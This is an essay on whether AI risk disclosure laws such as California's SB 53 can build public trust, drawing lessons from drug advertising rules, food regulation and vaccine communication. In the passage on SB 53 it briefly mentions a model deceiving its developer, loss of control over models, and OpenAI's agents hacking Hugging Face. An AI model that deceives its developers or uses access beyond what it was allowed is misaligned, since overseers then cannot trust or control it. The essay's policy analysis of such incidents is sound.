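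Nobody can say what trust in drug companies would be without the fair balance rule, because it covers the whole country and predates any useful polls. In 2023 only 18 percent of Americans told Gallup they had a positive view of the industry, though anger about prices probably explains much of its unpopularity. The rule takes up advertisers' airtime and requires the government to police them. By 2024 the regulator was sending only a handful of enforcement letters a year, compared with more than a hundred a year in the late 1990s.

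### What AI has so far

Of these practices, early disclosure is the most developed in AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for such reports.

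These reports go to officials, however. California exempts them from public records requests, and the state's yearly summary will not identify companies. Denmark, by contrast, announced its decision to the public the same day. Confidential reports may make AI safer, but they can do little for public trust unless the officials who read them issue warnings.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the first test, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' hacking of Hugging Face, so whether the public learns of such events still depends partly on companies' willingness to disclose them.

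Independent audits may do more for credibility because the company isn't assessing itself. Illinois will require large developers to have them every year from 2028. But audits can also mislead people. Boudewyns and colleagues describe a study of "breakthrough therapy", a label that US regulators give to some promising drugs. A third of doctors misunderstood how much evidence the label required, and many preferred drugs with the label to identical drugs without it. If doctors read too much into an official label, the public may well take "independently audited" to mean that a model is safe, when the auditor has checked only that the company followed its own framework.

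No American law requires AI advertisements to mention risks. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, but a commercial about nurses' notes that never mentions danger would comply. The closest equivalents to fair balance are voluntary. Leading companies publish long technical reports on new models, with test results and known failures, and Amodei discusses benefits and risks together in his essays, but few voters will read either. The drug experiments also suggest that a report of more than a hundred pages that mixes grave dangers with trivial faults is a poor way to tell people about the grave ones.

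AI mostly lacks the separation between safety and promotion that Britain made for food in 2000. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a ministry that also promotes AI. Their staff may be independent-minded, but a sceptical public has to accept that without proof, as it did with Britain's old agriculture ministry.

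A trusted regulator could make distrust of AI companies matter less. According to the Food Standards Agency, Kjærnes and colleagues (2007) studied six countries and found that where trust in food was high, people's trust in the state made up for their distrust of the food industry. American AI regulators would start at a disadvantage, because most Americans also doubt the government's AI policy.

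There is no AI equivalent of Eurajoki's veto. Some communities can refuse permission for a data centre, but that gives them no say over the models it runs. It is also unclear whose consent a company would need, because an AI catastrophe could affect everyone, whereas a nuclear waste store mainly affects the people who live near it. A campaign is under way for a national policy that would override state AI rules, much as Congress overruled Nevada. People who feel overruled by Washington may trust federal assurances about AI less, though a single national regulator could also be stronger than separate state offices.

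As of December 2026, no known study has measured whether these laws affect trust. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and few Americans are likely to have heard of it.

### When candour costs support

Openness about risks can frighten people away from useful things, which is the usual objection to it. In vaccine experiments by Petersen, Bor and colleagues, openness increased trust but reduced support. AI companies could reasonably fear that hospitals would turn down a helpful tool because its maker had talked about human extinction.

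One argument for candour is that trust matters most when people have to act on a warning. Lewandowsky, Schmid and colleagues therefore advise health authorities to admit uncertainty and avoid over-reassuring people or hiding negative information (*Lessons from COVID-19 for behavioural and communication interventions to enhance vaccine uptake*, 2023).

The reply depends on how likely an emergency warning is to be needed and how many more people would follow it because of earlier openness, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that openness about a product's risks puts off 5 people in every 100 who would have benefited from it, but preserves enough trust that 10 more people in every 100 follow a later emergency warning. Suppose too that following the warning does each of them 20 times as much good as the product would have. Openness is then worthwhile if the chance of ever needing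 the warning is above 5 / (10 × 20), or 2.5 percent. If only 1 more person in 100 follows the warning, the chance has to be above 25 percent. No experiment has measured how much openness increases the number of people who follow a later warning about AI, or apparently about anything else.

Trust may also matter less in a sudden emergency than the reply assumes. Petersen, Lindholt and Jørgensen report in *Håndteringen af Coronaepidemien og Borgernes Adfærd, Tillid og Trivsel*, a background paper for the Danish government, that in the first wave of COVID-19, people's sense of knowing what to do predicted their protective behaviour better than their trust in political institutions did. Clear information and trust in the overall strategy both mattered later. Most warnings about AI, unlike advice to wash hands, give people nothing to do, however much they trust the speaker.

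Admitting uncertainty about a danger can make it seem smaller. Boudewyns and colleagues describe an experiment in which messages saying that scientists were unsure about the harms of vaping led people to think it less risky. A chief executive who warns of an AI catastrophe but adds that nobody knows how likely it is may also make the danger seem smaller.

AI companies also have less incentive to be open about risks than the Danish Health Authority, which had no vaccine to sell. A company that tells customers about its model's dangers loses sales, while the benefit of a public that heeds warnings goes mostly to others, including its competitors. This is a practical argument for requiring openness by law.
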